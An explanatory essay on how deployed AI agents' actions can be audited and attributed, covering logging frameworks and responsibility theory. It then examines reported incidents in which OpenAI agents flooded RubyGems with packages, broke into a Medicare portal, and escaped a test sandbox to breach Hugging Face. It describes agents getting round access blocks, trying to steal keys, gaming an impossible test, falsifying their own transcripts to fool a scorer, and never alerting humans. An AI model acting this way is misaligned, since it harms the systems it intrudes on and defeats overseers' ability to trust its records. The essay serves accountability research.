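# Verifying what deployed AI agents do, and deciding who answers for it

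## What it means for an AI system's actions to be verifiable

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, so that it can act on other systems as well as produce text. Companies use agents to query databases, run code, send messages and make payments. In each case the model issues a request, known as a tool call, and ordinary software carries it out. An agent's action is verifiable if someone can check it from evidence, without taking the operator's word for it. Such checks matter most after something has gone wrong, when a customer, a regulator or a court wants to know what the agent did and who must answer for it.

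In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) describe a simple case in which a company's agent looks up customer records, queries an outside service, and then writes and sends an email for the employee who operates it. A day later the recipient complains that the email revealed information that should have stayed inside the company. The recipient can supply the text of the email, but an investigator would also need to know which records the agent had read, which model and software were running, whether a person had approved the email, what rule the company had set for customer data, and whether anyone had edited the logs since. Nian and colleagues judge that most agent systems now in use leave too little evidence to answer such questions with confidence.

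### Four claims under one word

Calling an agent's action "verifiable" can mean any of four things: that a particular model and particular software ran, that the action took place, that someone entitled to authorise it did so, or that it complied with a stated rule. Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others. For example, a company might prove that an agent's email left its server at a given minute but have no evidence that anyone approved it. If an employee did approve it, they might have broken the company's own rule by doing so.

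Much of the evidence for these claims depends on three techniques from computer security. The first is the hash, a short fingerprint of data that changes if the data change. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a text of any length into 256 bits, and altering one letter of the email gives a different result. An investigator who has the hash of the original can tell whether a copy is faithful, but the hash alone does not show who made it.

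A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can make and that anyone with the matching public key can check. If a mail system signs its records, a record altered afterwards will fail the check. But a valid signature shows only which key was used, so a thief who has copied the key can make signatures that also pass.

Attestation is signed evidence, usually from hardware, of which software a machine is running. Typically the processor hashes a program as it loads and signs the result with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. The checker then compares that hash with the hash of the expected program. Attestation identifies the software but doesn't measure its quality, so an email agent that makes careless mistakes can still pass.

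| Claim | Evidence it needs | What the checker must still trust |
|---|---|---|
| This model and software ran | Attestation that covers both the program and the model's weights | The chip, its manufacturer, and whoever supplied the hash for comparison |
| This action took place | A receipt or log entry made at the time, ideally with a matching record from the service at the other end | The component that wrote the entry |
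| Someone authorised it | A signed permission that names the action, its limits and the person who gave it | That only this person could use the key, and that they saw what they were approving |
| It complied with a stated rule | The rule in force at the time and every recorded fact on which it depends | That the record is complete and that the rule captures what the company meant |

Proving that an action took place is difficult because the checker has to trust parts of the system that recorded it. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) presents PunkGo, a program that runs on a person's own computer and logs what agents do there. The log is tamper-evident, meaning that a checker can detect later changes to its entries. Zhang treats the agent as untrustworthy, but the checker must still assume that the recording program is correct, the processor and storage work properly, and nobody can find two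 inputs with the same hash.

Even then, the log may not match what happened, as Zhang acknowledges. An agent runs commands outside PunkGo and afterwards submits hashes of each command's input and output, together with its exit code. PunkGo checks that the submission has the right format and records it, so the log contains what agents claim to have done. A log of this kind could hold an intact entry for an email that the mail server had refused to deliver. The receiving server's own records would expose the discrepancy.

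The other weak point is the owner of the machine. Anyone with full administrative rights can stop the recorder, rewrite its storage and rebuild the log so that it looks consistent again. Zhang says PunkGo does not defend against this attacker. As future work, Zhang proposes running the recorder in a protected area of the processor, with attestation, and depositing the log's summary hash with outsiders. This matters in the email case because the company that runs the agent also runs the log and has the most to gain from editing it. Unless some of the evidence is beyond the company's control, outsiders have to trust the company's account.

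### Accountability, auditability and auditing

Evidence for single claims is not enough to support a finding about the whole incident. Nian and colleagues distinguish between accountability, auditability and auditing. Accountability is the goal, and it means that an auditor can determine whether the system complied with policy and can assign responsibility for violations. Auditability makes this possible, and a system has it when it produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence. Auditing is the work of reconstructing what happened, checking it against the rules and assigning responsibility.

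Their central thesis is that no agent system can be accountable without being auditable. Given their definitions this is close to a truism, since an auditor without evidence can determine nothing. The more useful part of the paper is its account of what the evidence must contain. Nian and colleagues write a defensible verdict as a set of five items:

V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

Here, s is the action under audit, c is its context, ν is the finding (comply or violate) under a stated policy, r is the responsible component or chain of components, and σ is the guarantee that protects the record from alteration. Each item must meet its own condition, and the email shows how an audit can fail on any one of them.

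An action is recoverable only if the log keeps enough detail to reconstruct it. Suppose a log lists an agent's database query, its call to an outside service and the email it sent, but records only the tool name and time for each. Every action is present, but nobody can tell from the log what the agent disclosed. The paper therefore uses two measures. The action coverage rate is the share of relevant actions that appear in the record. Record fidelity is the average share of the necessary fields that are kept for each recorded action. If reconstructing each action in this example takes five fields (say tool, time, arguments, output and caller), coverage is 1 and fidelity is 0.4, because the log includes every action but keeps only two of the five fields.

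**Coverage of the whole run.** Suppose the log contains the query and the final email in full but omits what happened in between: the agent first tried to send a different email, a policy check blocked it, the agent rewrote the text and tried again, and a person approved the second version. An auditor cannot distinguish a clean run from a retry that got round the check. Nian and colleagues measure both the share of phases that the record covers and the amount of activity in the gaps, because a record that covers nine phases in ten may be missing one step or a thousand. If the log shows no approval, either none took place or nobody recorded it. Explicit markers at the start and end of each phase might resolve this, but Nian and colleagues leave the measurement problem open.

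The company might forbid an agent from making any external network call after accessing a certain class of data unless it has first sanitised the data. Even if the log covers every action and every phase, it may lack a field for the class of data that the query returned. The finding is then "undecidable from the record" rather than "comply" or "violate". The paper proves that if a rule depends on a field, and that field is missing from every step that could have supplied it, the rule is undecidable however many events the system has logged. The designer of the log therefore determines which rules can be checked, often months before any incident.

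The framework covers only "structural policies", which are rules that a machine can check from recorded fields, such as "this tool requires prior approval". A rule against disclosing information that could identify a customer depends on what the words of the email mean, and the paper leaves such rules as an open problem. The complaint in the email case concerns a rule of this kind. An auditor could establish mechanically that the agent skipped the sanitising step, but would probably need human judgement to decide whether the message gave away too much.

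**Attributable responsibility.** Suppose one agent passed the task to a second, which picked a third-party skill (a package of instructions and code that an agent loads for a particular job), and the skill called the outside service that returned the sensitive data. The log identifies only the second agent, as the sender. An investigator can check the rule and see that it was broken, but can see only the last links in the chain from user to agent to skill to tool to service.

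**Intact evidence.** Finally, the records may meet every requirement above and still sit in a database table that the company's staff can edit. The paper grades protection in four levels: none; append-only, where nobody can delete or reorder entries; hash-chained, where each entry is tied to its neighbour by a hash, so changing one invalidates the links that follow; and signed, where an outsider can check the entries without relying on the original system. Signing the log after the complaint arrives helps little, because the signature cannot rule out earlier changes.

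Each condition can fail on its own, but some failures affect the others. A record that anyone could have altered undermines the other four conditions, and a missing action or phase may make it impossible to tell whether a rule was followed. Auditability is formally defined relative to a set of rules and to minimum scores chosen for each deployment, and the paper gives no guidance on how high those scores should be. The paper also acknowledges that it has no formal proof that five conditions are enough and does not yet include a complete audit of a single deployed system. Its tests of a recorder called Aegis do suggest that collecting much of the evidence is practical.

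Fuller records also increase the privacy risk. A log that preserves the whole email is a second copy of the information that should not have leaked. Redaction, encryption or storing hashes instead of content could reduce this risk, but Nian and colleagues do not establish which would leave enough detail for an audit.

### From the cause of an action to the party who answers for it

Although the fourth condition uses the word "responsibility", the record can establish only attribution, which is the fact of which system, component or party caused an action. Responsibility is the duty of a person or organisation to explain, correct or pay for an action, and liability is responsibility that a court can enforce. A finding that a certain skill fetched the customer's data attributes the action to that skill, but does not settle whether the skill's author, the company or anyone else owes the customer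 something.

Philosophers make a similar distinction between causal and moral responsibility. In *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, Lauwaert and Oimann (2025) imagine a scientist who stumbles because a fly gets in her eye, drops a glass tube and releases a poison that kills her colleagues. She is causally responsible for the deaths. If she had dropped the tube on purpose, she would also be morally responsible and could properly be blamed or punished. They add role responsibility, the duties that come with a position, such as checking the tubes for cracks.

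The party who must answer for a harm need not be the one who caused it. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) point out that a society may designate someone as accountable because they have the money to pay, can explain what happened or hold a certain office. Following the political scientist Mark Bovens, they treat accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, meaning a person or body that is owed an explanation by the actor and can pass judgement and perhaps impose a sanction. Accountability therefore requires specifying who is accountable, for what, to whom and under which circumstances, and a log won't contain all of this information. The thesis of Nian and colleagues also needs qualifying, because a company may have to answer for the email even if nobody finds out which component went wrong.

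An ordinary agent involves several parties. The developer trained the model or built the agent. The deployer, here the company, put it to use and connected it to the customer records. The user gave it the task and may have approved the message. Tool providers supplied the skill, the mail connection and the outside service. Each party controlled part of what happened and may hold only part of the evidence.

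This is the problem of many hands, one of four barriers to accountability that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described in 1996 and later revisited with Cooper and colleagues. Another is blaming the computer as if it were a moral actor, which the phrase "the agent did it" encourages. Lauwaert and Oimann illustrate the problem of many hands with the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry that capsized near Zeebrugge in March 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, someone else had not checked them, and the ship's design was also flawed. Several people were responsible, but it was hard to work out what each was responsible for and to what extent. Better records can help with this kind of problem.

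Verifying an AI system's actions may not help if nobody is responsible for them. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias argued that machines that learn can produce this result. He holds that people are justly responsible only for what they can control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose among alternatives. With a traditional machine, the operator is responsible while it works as the operating manual specifies, and the manufacturer is responsible if it does not. Matthias imagines a lift that learns from the traffic in its building and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had changed its own parameters since installation and that nobody could have predicted this behaviour. On Matthias's argument, nobody had enough control over the lift to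 be justly blamed.

Many current agents run on models whose weights stay fixed during use, so the lift is not an exact parallel. But an agent's behaviour also depends on the documents, tools and stored notes it encounters, which the developer does not choose, so Matthias's worry about control passing from the maker to the environment still applies.

Lauwaert and Oimann reply that he asks for too much control. A driver who knows she has epilepsy and injures a cyclist during a seizure has no control of the wheel at that moment, but she is still responsible because she knew the risk and chose to drive. By the same reasoning, a company that gives an agent both customer records and an email account cannot excuse itself by saying it did not foresee this particular message, since a leak of customer data is an obvious danger of that arrangement. The reply is persuasive for familiar kinds of harm,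 but it does not close the gap entirely. Lauwaert and Oimann accept that a gap may remain where nobody could have foreseen the consequences. A log of earlier blocked emails would be good evidence of what the company knew.

Lauwaert and Oimann also observe that a programmer can sometimes fix a faulty system, and so keep the problem from recurring, even when no one is a candidate for punishment. Reducing the chance of harm is a different aim from assigning responsibility for it. A filter that stops most improper emails reduces the chance of harm, but if one gets through and leaks a customer's data, that customer still needs to know who must answer for it.

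## The RubyGems attack: attributing agents' actions from outside

In the email case, the recipient knew which company had sent the message. The staff of RubyGems, the standard service for publishing and downloading code packages in the Ruby programming language, did not know who was responsible when thousands of unwanted packages arrived in May 2026. They could inspect everything the attackers uploaded, but four months passed before anyone publicly identified the operator, and those who did were outsiders with no access to the operator's records.

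### From the first upload to OpenAI's confirmation

The fullest account is Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026), *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*. They date the earliest package to 5 May and the first with "oai" in its name to 8 May. On 11 and 12 May the agents submitted more than 2,000 packages. RubyGems stopped new users from signing up on 12 May and reported a day later that the flood had ended. It removed more than 500 malicious packages and reopened registration on 16 May. Five more packages appeared on 26 and 27 May, and another 83 on 18 June.

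Maciej Mensfeld, who works on RubyGems security, called the May flood of packages a "major malicious attack", but its source was unknown, according to The Hacker News' *RubyGems Suspends New Signups After Hundreds of Malicious Packages Are Uploaded* (2026). The security firm Socket examined more than 150 packages that contained pages copied from the websites of three London councils. The Hacker News' *GemStuffer Abuses 150+ RubyGems to Exfiltrate Scraped U.K. Council Portal Data* (2026) reported that Socket thought the packages might be spam, an experimental worm, a deliberate test of the registry's defences, or an automated scraper using RubyGems for storage. The last guess was close, but it didn't identify whose scraper it was. The purpose was also puzzling, since anyone could read the council pages directly.

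The agents had reached the web indirectly through RubyDoc.info, a separate site that automatically builds documentation for packages published on RubyGems. They published packages that caused the build to run their code, used RubyDoc's servers to fetch the council pages, and stored the results in new packages. Kitts and colleagues found that the agents had also tried to steal other users' API keys, the secret codes that let a program act on a user's behalf. This attempt relied on a flaw in RubyGems that other people discovered and fixed only later.

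Kitts and colleagues published their findings on 11 September. They credit another researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, with first noticing that agents had probably uploaded packages to RubyGems. OpenAI confirmed within days that the agents were its own.

### Could an impostor have left the same traces?

Kitts and colleagues worked from the public packages and conversations with RubyGems and RubyDoc.info. They could not see the agents' instructions or reasoning, so they had to infer who operated the agents from circumstantial traces. Such a trace points to OpenAI only to the extent that its agents were more likely than anyone else to leave it.

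The weakest clue is that a language model appears to have written the packages. The researchers ran some of them through Pangram, a program that estimates whether text is machine-written, and it classed them as entirely AI-generated. But many human attackers now use models to write code, and a person could have published these packages. Kitts and colleagues treat this clue as evidence of an agent swarm, but not of its origin.

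The names point more specifically to OpenAI. Hundreds of packages have "oai" in their names, fifteen list "oai" as their author, and one gives a Gmail address that begins with "openai". An impostor could easily have typed all of this. A customer running an OpenAI model might also have chosen these labels, in which case OpenAI would have developed the model but not deployed it.

It is still hard to believe that someone deliberately framed OpenAI, because the attempt would have worked so badly. Most of the names look like "oaibx0092307", and the security firms that examined the packages in May did not name OpenAI. Someone who wanted OpenAI to take the blame would presumably have left a more obvious sign. Nobody invented the names afterwards to fit the theory, either. OSV's *MAL-2026-8205* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, lists the package "oaifx9667097" as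 malicious. The entry dates from 7 July, two months before the researchers' report, which lists the same package.

The third clue links the packages to DSEWiki, a little-known German wiki for software developers. In May, agents working on timed web-lookup tasks had taken it over and used it as a message board, where they asked one another for answers, pooled results and exchanged ways to get round their restrictions. The Russian magazine Xakep, in *Агентов OpenAI связали с атакой на RubyGems* (2026), puts the number of messages at about 18,000. Three of the four people who had reported on the wiki later wrote the RubyGems report. The programmer Simon Willison, in a post also titled *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (2026), notes that OpenAI had already confirmed that the wiki agents were its own, and he finds the overlap with the wiki the most convincing clue.

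The June agents' activity overlaps with the wiki agents' much more closely than the May agents' does. According to a passage quoted in The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agents Linked to RubyGems Campaign That Gained RCE on RubyDoc Servers* (2026), the June agents sought 49 of the same files as the wiki agents. The May agents sought different but similar files, mostly from UK local government, and used the same methods. For example, 1,397 packages mention r.jina.ai, a service for retrieving web pages that the wiki agents had used heavily. Many also mention example.com, which the wiki agents used when testing whether they could post. Both addresses are open to anyone, so another developer's agents could easily have used them in the same way.

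The 49 files are harder to explain as the work of an impostor. An impostor would have had to find the obscure wiki by 18 June, pick out the files and try to get them through RubyGems, almost three months before the researchers publicly linked the wiki to OpenAI. That was possible, since the wiki was public, but the impostor would have had no obvious motive. A more realistic alternative is that another developer's agents were working through the same test questions and so needed the same files.

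The clues are stronger together than separately. The names suggest OpenAI, but they are easy to fake. The shared files are harder to fake, but on their own they suggest only that whoever ran the wiki agents was also behind this attack. OpenAI's earlier admission identifies that operator. Even so, the best evidence concerns the 83 packages from June, and the case for the 2,000 or so from May depends more on the names and on similar habits.

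### What the researchers, OpenAI and RubyGems each said

Kitts and colleagues wrote that they "believe" internal OpenAI agents made the packages. They said they did not know why the agents chose this strategy or whether it succeeded.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that "our agents used the RubyGems platform to access the internet" for benign tasks and to retrieve public information, according to a Reuters report carried by The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. The company added that this appeared to be part of a training run. The statement is better evidence of who ran the agents than any outside clue, because OpenAI could check its own records and, with a stock-market flotation ahead, had little reason to admit to an attack it had not carried out.

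But the spokesperson's statement confirms less than the researchers alleged. It omits the number of packages, the code that ran on RubyDoc's servers and the attempt to steal keys. The spokesperson called the tasks OpenAI gave the agents benign, but that does not settle whether the agents' methods, which forced RubyGems to close registration, were acceptable.

RubyGems was more cautious than either. In a blog post on the day of the researchers' report, it said it could not determine whether AI agents had created or published the packages. TechRadar's *RubyGems say OpenAI agents responsible for undisclosed swarm attack against its infrastructure* (2026) credits RubyGems with both the report and its conclusion. This mistake presents an inference by outsiders as a finding by the victim, which would normally have better records of the attack.

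The accounts given by RubyGems and the researchers are compatible. A package registry can record which account uploaded a file and when, but not whether a person, a script or an agent controlled the account. RubyGems may also have been considering a larger set of packages than the researchers were. In *Inside the RubyGems Supply Chain Attack*, Mend.io, a company that helps to secure the service, describes tens of thousands of packages from thousands of accounts, many times the number that Kitts and colleagues attribute to the agents. If both counts are right, someone else may have published some of the packages. OpenAI's general confirmation does not establish who published any particular one.

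The outcome of the attempted key theft is also uncertain. RubyGems said its investigation found no evidence that the attempts succeeded. Kitts and colleagues reported this too, but did not entirely rule out success, because RubyGems had confirmed to them that the method could have worked under certain conditions.

The attribution to OpenAI is therefore convincing, but outsiders cannot verify much of what the agents did. Without access to OpenAI's records, they cannot check which model ran, what instructions it had, or whether the company noticed the activity in May.

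### An Australian government portal

On 18 June, the day of the last known RubyGems uploads, an OpenAI agent broke into a portal that researchers use to obtain aggregate statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. OpenAI had set the agent to research medical spending, and when the portal blocked its access to certain information, the agent got round the block. It reached both public and non-public files, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

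The Australian government announced the breach on 24 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had given no notice until 10 September. He also said an investigation would examine why the government's own systems had missed the intrusion, as Cyprus Mail reported in *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

Almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which the government released to parliament on 23 November, give a more detailed chronology. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets it out in Australian time, which puts the intrusion early on 19 June. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, after reviewing "billions" of training and evaluation runs. The company began the review after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. At 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services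 Australia, which runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tip-offs from the public. Staff found the message almost 36 hours later in a daily check of the inbox. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator.

The email was more detailed than OpenAI's later public statement, which mentioned aggregate health statistics and internal file names. In the email, OpenAI said the model had run commands on the server without an account or password. The model had then read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had seen patient records or credentials, deleted data, or kept a way back in. It also offered to supply supporting evidence, which Services Australia needed because its own staff had not known about the intrusion.

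According to the November chronology, the agent had first tried and failed to get non-public medical data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. In September, Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles had described the agent's contact with three other public bodies, including the institute, as apparently "entirely normal". Both accounts are consistent with the agent obtaining only public information there, but trying to reach restricted data is hardly normal use. The breach has since strengthened the Australian government's case for AI safety legislation in 2027, and the RubyGems findings came as more US lawmakers were calling for new rules.

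### Not found, or not told?

| | RubyGems | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' activity | 5 May to 18 June | 18 June |
| Victim's side noticed | 11 May | 11 September, on reading OpenAI's email |
| OpenAI found it | Date unknown | By 12 August |
| Who identified the operator to the victim | Outside researchers, by 11 September | OpenAI, by email sent on 10 September |

RubyGems noticed the attack almost at once and could study the packages, but could not tell whom to contact. Services Australia did not know it had been attacked until the operator told it. An identifier attached to each agent's requests might have helped RubyGems, provided that agents looking for ways around their restrictions did not remove it. The identifier would have done little for Services Australia unless someone had been looking at the traffic.

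OpenAI's part in the RubyGems delay is harder to judge. Infosecurity Magazine quotes the researchers as saying they understood from people in the RubyGems community that OpenAI had never told the community of its role. The claim is second-hand, but OpenAI's reported reply did not dispute it. If the claim is true, Willison sees two explanations and considers both bad. Either OpenAI still could not find the attack in its logs after the Hugging Face and wiki incidents, or it knew about the attack and chose not to contact RubyGems.

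The evidence suggests that OpenAI had not found the RubyGems activity between May and July. The company started its broad review only after the July break-in, and its security team apparently did not record the Medicare intrusion for almost two months. Since the review was retrospective, the relevant data may have existed all along, but unexamined records would have been of little use to a victim. Alternatively, someone at OpenAI may have seen the RubyGems activity earlier and classed it as ordinary web research, which would fit the company's description of the tasks as benign.

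By September the balance is less clear. OpenAI confirmed the RubyGems incident within days of the report and referred to a review, which suggests that it either already knew or could find the activity quickly once it knew where to look. Its review had by then identified a single agent's visit to a statistics portal, and an upload of more than 2,000 packages should have been at least as easy to spot. The Standard reported that OpenAI had also kept quiet about the German wiki while it dealt with the Hugging Face break-in. In the Medicare case, OpenAI waited about four weeks after documenting the intrusion to send an email.

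This evidence doesn't prove that OpenAI knew about the RubyGems attack and withheld the information. Its review was very large and may not have reached the May runs. It also sent the Medicare notice in the same week as the researchers' report, so it might have been about to notify RubyGems too. Still, the Medicare documents show that OpenAI could know of an intrusion for weeks without telling the victim. Deciding between these explanations would require knowing when someone at OpenAI first recognised the RubyGems activity, which only OpenAI's internal records could establish.

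## The Hugging Face break-in: what the developer's own records showed

Nobody outside OpenAI could check the RubyGems attack against the company's records. After a more serious break-in two months later, OpenAI let three outside researchers read many of its records. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, and it had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw. The test's designers estimate that 30–40% of the programs cannot be broken into that way, and agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. Some got out of their isolated environment and reached the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they entered the production systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform.

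### What Hugging Face could establish alone

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, explains that the company uses a language model to separate security signals from routine noise, and that a combination of these signals exposed the attack. Its staff then used AI agents to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events and reconstructed the sequence in hours instead of days. They concluded that an autonomous system of agents had carried out the whole intrusion. They also identified which credentials the attacking agents had touched, and found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets.

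Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reported that Hugging Face first tried leading commercial models for the analysis, but their safety restrictions blocked work on malicious code. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines. A victim without the equipment to do this might have had a complete log but no quick way to analyze it.

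Hugging Face still did not know whose agents they were. It wrongly suggested that the attacker had either broken the restrictions on a commercial model or used a downloadable model that had none. In its technical report, OpenAI says it detected suspicious activity inside its own systems on 19 July and linked it to Hugging Face the next day. It made the link partly by accident. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

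Hugging Face later published a fuller chronology. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a passage that reports about 17,600 agent actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face reconstructed these actions from logs on an outside computing service that the agents had used, so its account did not rest on its own records alone.

### Three investigators and 1,300 transcripts

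The outside study of OpenAI's records is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that tests what advanced AI systems can do, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits between 29 July and 16 August.

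The evidence came mainly from two sources. One was a copy of a message board, containing more than 70,000 messages and files, that the agents had improvised even though OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from each other. The other was a set of about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's tool calls, their results, and the agent's written reasoning. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

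OpenAI had selected the first transcripts, so the investigators needed to know what they were missing. On their second visit, they drew 100 messages at random from the board and tried to find the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those to the about 285 transcripts they had at the time. OpenAI repeated the exercise with a larger sample and estimated that the investigators' transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

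For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some already in the first set. This time it chose them with a simple search for agents that had used the board. The investigators drew a new sample of 100 messages. They found the exact tool call behind 93, identified a likely author for six more, and could not trace the remaining one.

The investigators conclude that the agents in the final set wrote "well over 95%" of the board's messages. That slightly overstates the evidence, because matching all but one of 100 sampled messages to those agents is compatible with a true share of about 95%. Many transcripts were also missing stretches of activity, so the investigators estimated that they could see a little over 90% of the activity. Sampling the board could not reveal agents that never used it or messages that agents exchanged elsewhere. Scans of the transcripts suggested that such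 messages were a small minority.

Many transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), far more than three people could read, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol search the whole set twelve times. Each search looked for one kind of behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face, altering a transcript or warning a human. For each stretch of text, the model listed the relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another AI agent read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of others, then wrote a summary, and the investigators checked what they could. The figure of 700 attackers comes from one of these searches, so it depends on a model's judgement of what counted as taking part.

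That judgement was sometimes poor. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described an attacking agent submitting a malicious change to Hugging Face under an innocent label, but did not make clear that this was deceptive. GPT-5.6 Sol had also powered some of the attacking agents, so the investigators were using a model to examine copies of itself. They did not notice it lying, but say they cannot rule that out. They also say the work would have been infeasible in the time without AI.

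**Reconstructing times.** The transcripts had approximate start and end times but none for individual actions. The investigators looked for moments when an agent had happened to learn the real time, for example by running a command that prints the date. They treated these as fixed points and spaced the messages between them evenly. If message *a* came at time t_a and message *b* at time t_b, then message *k* between them gets the time

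t_k = t_a + (k − a)/(b − a) × (t_b − t_a)

If message 200 came at 10:00 and message 240 at 10:20, message 210 gets an estimated time of 10:05. That will be wrong if one command in between ran for fifteen minutes and the others took seconds.

To test the method, the investigators hid a known time and estimated it from its neighbours. In about 139,000 such trials, the median error was about 12 seconds and 99.8% of estimates fell within five minutes of the true time, but the worst was off by about nine hours. Known times tend to cluster, so the trials mostly tested stretches where times are easy to estimate. OpenAI also looked up the exact times of 20 actions, and the estimates were right to within a few minutes. Errors of hours remain possible near the start or end of a transcript and wherever known times are sparse. Such errors would hardly change the overall account of an attack that lasted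 days, but they could change a finding about which agent did something first. In one case, the reconstruction placed an altered tool call before the message board existed, and the investigators suspect a mistake in the order or timing.

Despite these weaknesses, the transcripts gave direct evidence of the agents' motives, which Hugging Face had to infer. In the passage Schneier quotes, Hugging Face says it believes the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents examine the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in the hour when recruitment peaked. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the program that scored the test, and 89 in finding solutions or other agents' attempts. The main motive was learning about the scorer for about 60 agents and finding solutions or attempts for about 30. Hugging Face was therefore partly right, although the investigators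 had no time to check these classifications closely.

### Transcripts that the agents had altered

In at least 96 of the transcripts, a little over 7%, the agent had falsified the record of some of its own tool calls. In one, the agent appears to run a command that should print "REAL", but the recorded output is "SPOOFTEST". The agent had run something else. All the alterations that the investigators found were small, obvious tests like this one. Because the transcripts are very long, the share of tool calls that are false must be far lower than 7%.

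The true number of altered transcripts is probably higher than 96. An early sweep for deception missed the alterations, and the later sweep that found the 96 missed several others, including some by the agent that had founded the message board. At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and around half did under looser criteria. Their written reasoning suggests that they wanted to fool an automated scorer, which they wrongly expected to read the transcripts. They do not seem to have been thinking of the human investigators, who had to rely on the same transcripts.

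Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that an agent made a more serious change without anyone finding it. They would expect an agent to progress from a crude test to a change that leaves no trace through intermediate attempts, and to have seen some of those. They also observe that an agent's preparations for altering a tool call stayed visible in its transcript. This is a good argument against large-scale concealment, but a weaker one against one or two isolated cases, because the sweep missed examples that the investigators knew about.

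The copy of the message board raises a similar doubt. OpenAI made the copy on 20 July, and by 19 July agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held the board. The investigators found attempts to edit or delete messages but found none that succeeded. They think it unlikely that agents materially changed the copy, but they cannot rule it out.

A log is weak evidence when the system it describes can influence it, even if only a few entries are false. Suppose a fault deletes one entry in a hundred at random. An investigator can still estimate what the agent usually did, and will probably have the entry for any particular action. But if the agent can choose which entry to change, the false one may be the only one that matters. Like PunkGo's log, a signed log can preserve, unchanged, an entry that was false from the start. Either the agent must be unable to influence the recorder,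 or an investigator needs a second record to compare with the first.

The victim's logs can serve as that second record, as the receiving mail server's could in the email case. A request that appears in Hugging Face's log but not in the transcripts would suggest that a transcript entry is false or missing. Comparing the two would be a more reliable test than asking a model to look for suspicious passages.

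The victim is also better placed to know what harm the agents did. Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face found most of the 17,600 actions failed. It also quotes an observation that every destructive command the agents sent to the company's cloud service was a "dry run", which simulates a command without carrying it out. These facts are directly relevant to what OpenAI might owe, and a list of attempted commands would not establish them.

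Even so, the agents may have been able to change the logs stored on Hugging Face's machines. OpenAI reports that the agents gained full control of at least one production machine and the equivalent of administrator access to a cluster of them. The two companies' records are most convincing where they agree, since an agent would have had to falsify both in the same way.

### How independent was the investigation?

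METR took no payment from OpenAI for the work but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which the investigators estimate was worth about $400,000.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. It let the investigators quote at most thirty passages of the agents' reasoning, while their private version quoted more than 100. It also withheld some numbers, and details of how it had trained and used the internal model. In return, the investigators could state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important that the text did not mention. They state that it had not. OpenAI also commented on structure, emphasis and tone, and the investigators made some changes in response.

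The two sides also agreed on seven questions. Six concerned the models, their instructions, their actions and reasoning, and whether they had concealed things or worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the ExploitGym test had contributed to the behaviour. OpenAI also chose the period under study, 26 June to 13 July. The agreement did not cover OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies, the effectiveness of its safeguards, the full extent of the security breach, or how training had produced the behaviour.

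There is a fair case for calling the investigation independent. The investigators designed their own analysis and pressed for more data until they could measure what was missing. They also published findings that reflected badly on OpenAI. Over 90% of the agents active on the board when the attack took off soon joined it. Only a handful considered alerting a human, and none tried to. The long account of errors and gaps also lets readers discount particular claims, which they could not do with a bare verdict.

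Critics replied that the team was far too small and the scope far too narrow, since agents had compromised OpenAI's own systems before and after the period the investigators studied in detail. The investigators could not search those systems themselves, so they had to request data and rely on OpenAI's assurance that the transcripts were unredacted. METR also needs good relations with the companies it studies. Wijk and colleagues admit that their worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in the future affected some of their drafting and editing decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

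On balance, the investigators analysed the evidence independently, but OpenAI had a large say in what evidence they saw and which questions they could answer. This matters for deciding who is responsible, because the excluded questions include what people at OpenAI knew before the attack and what they did about it.

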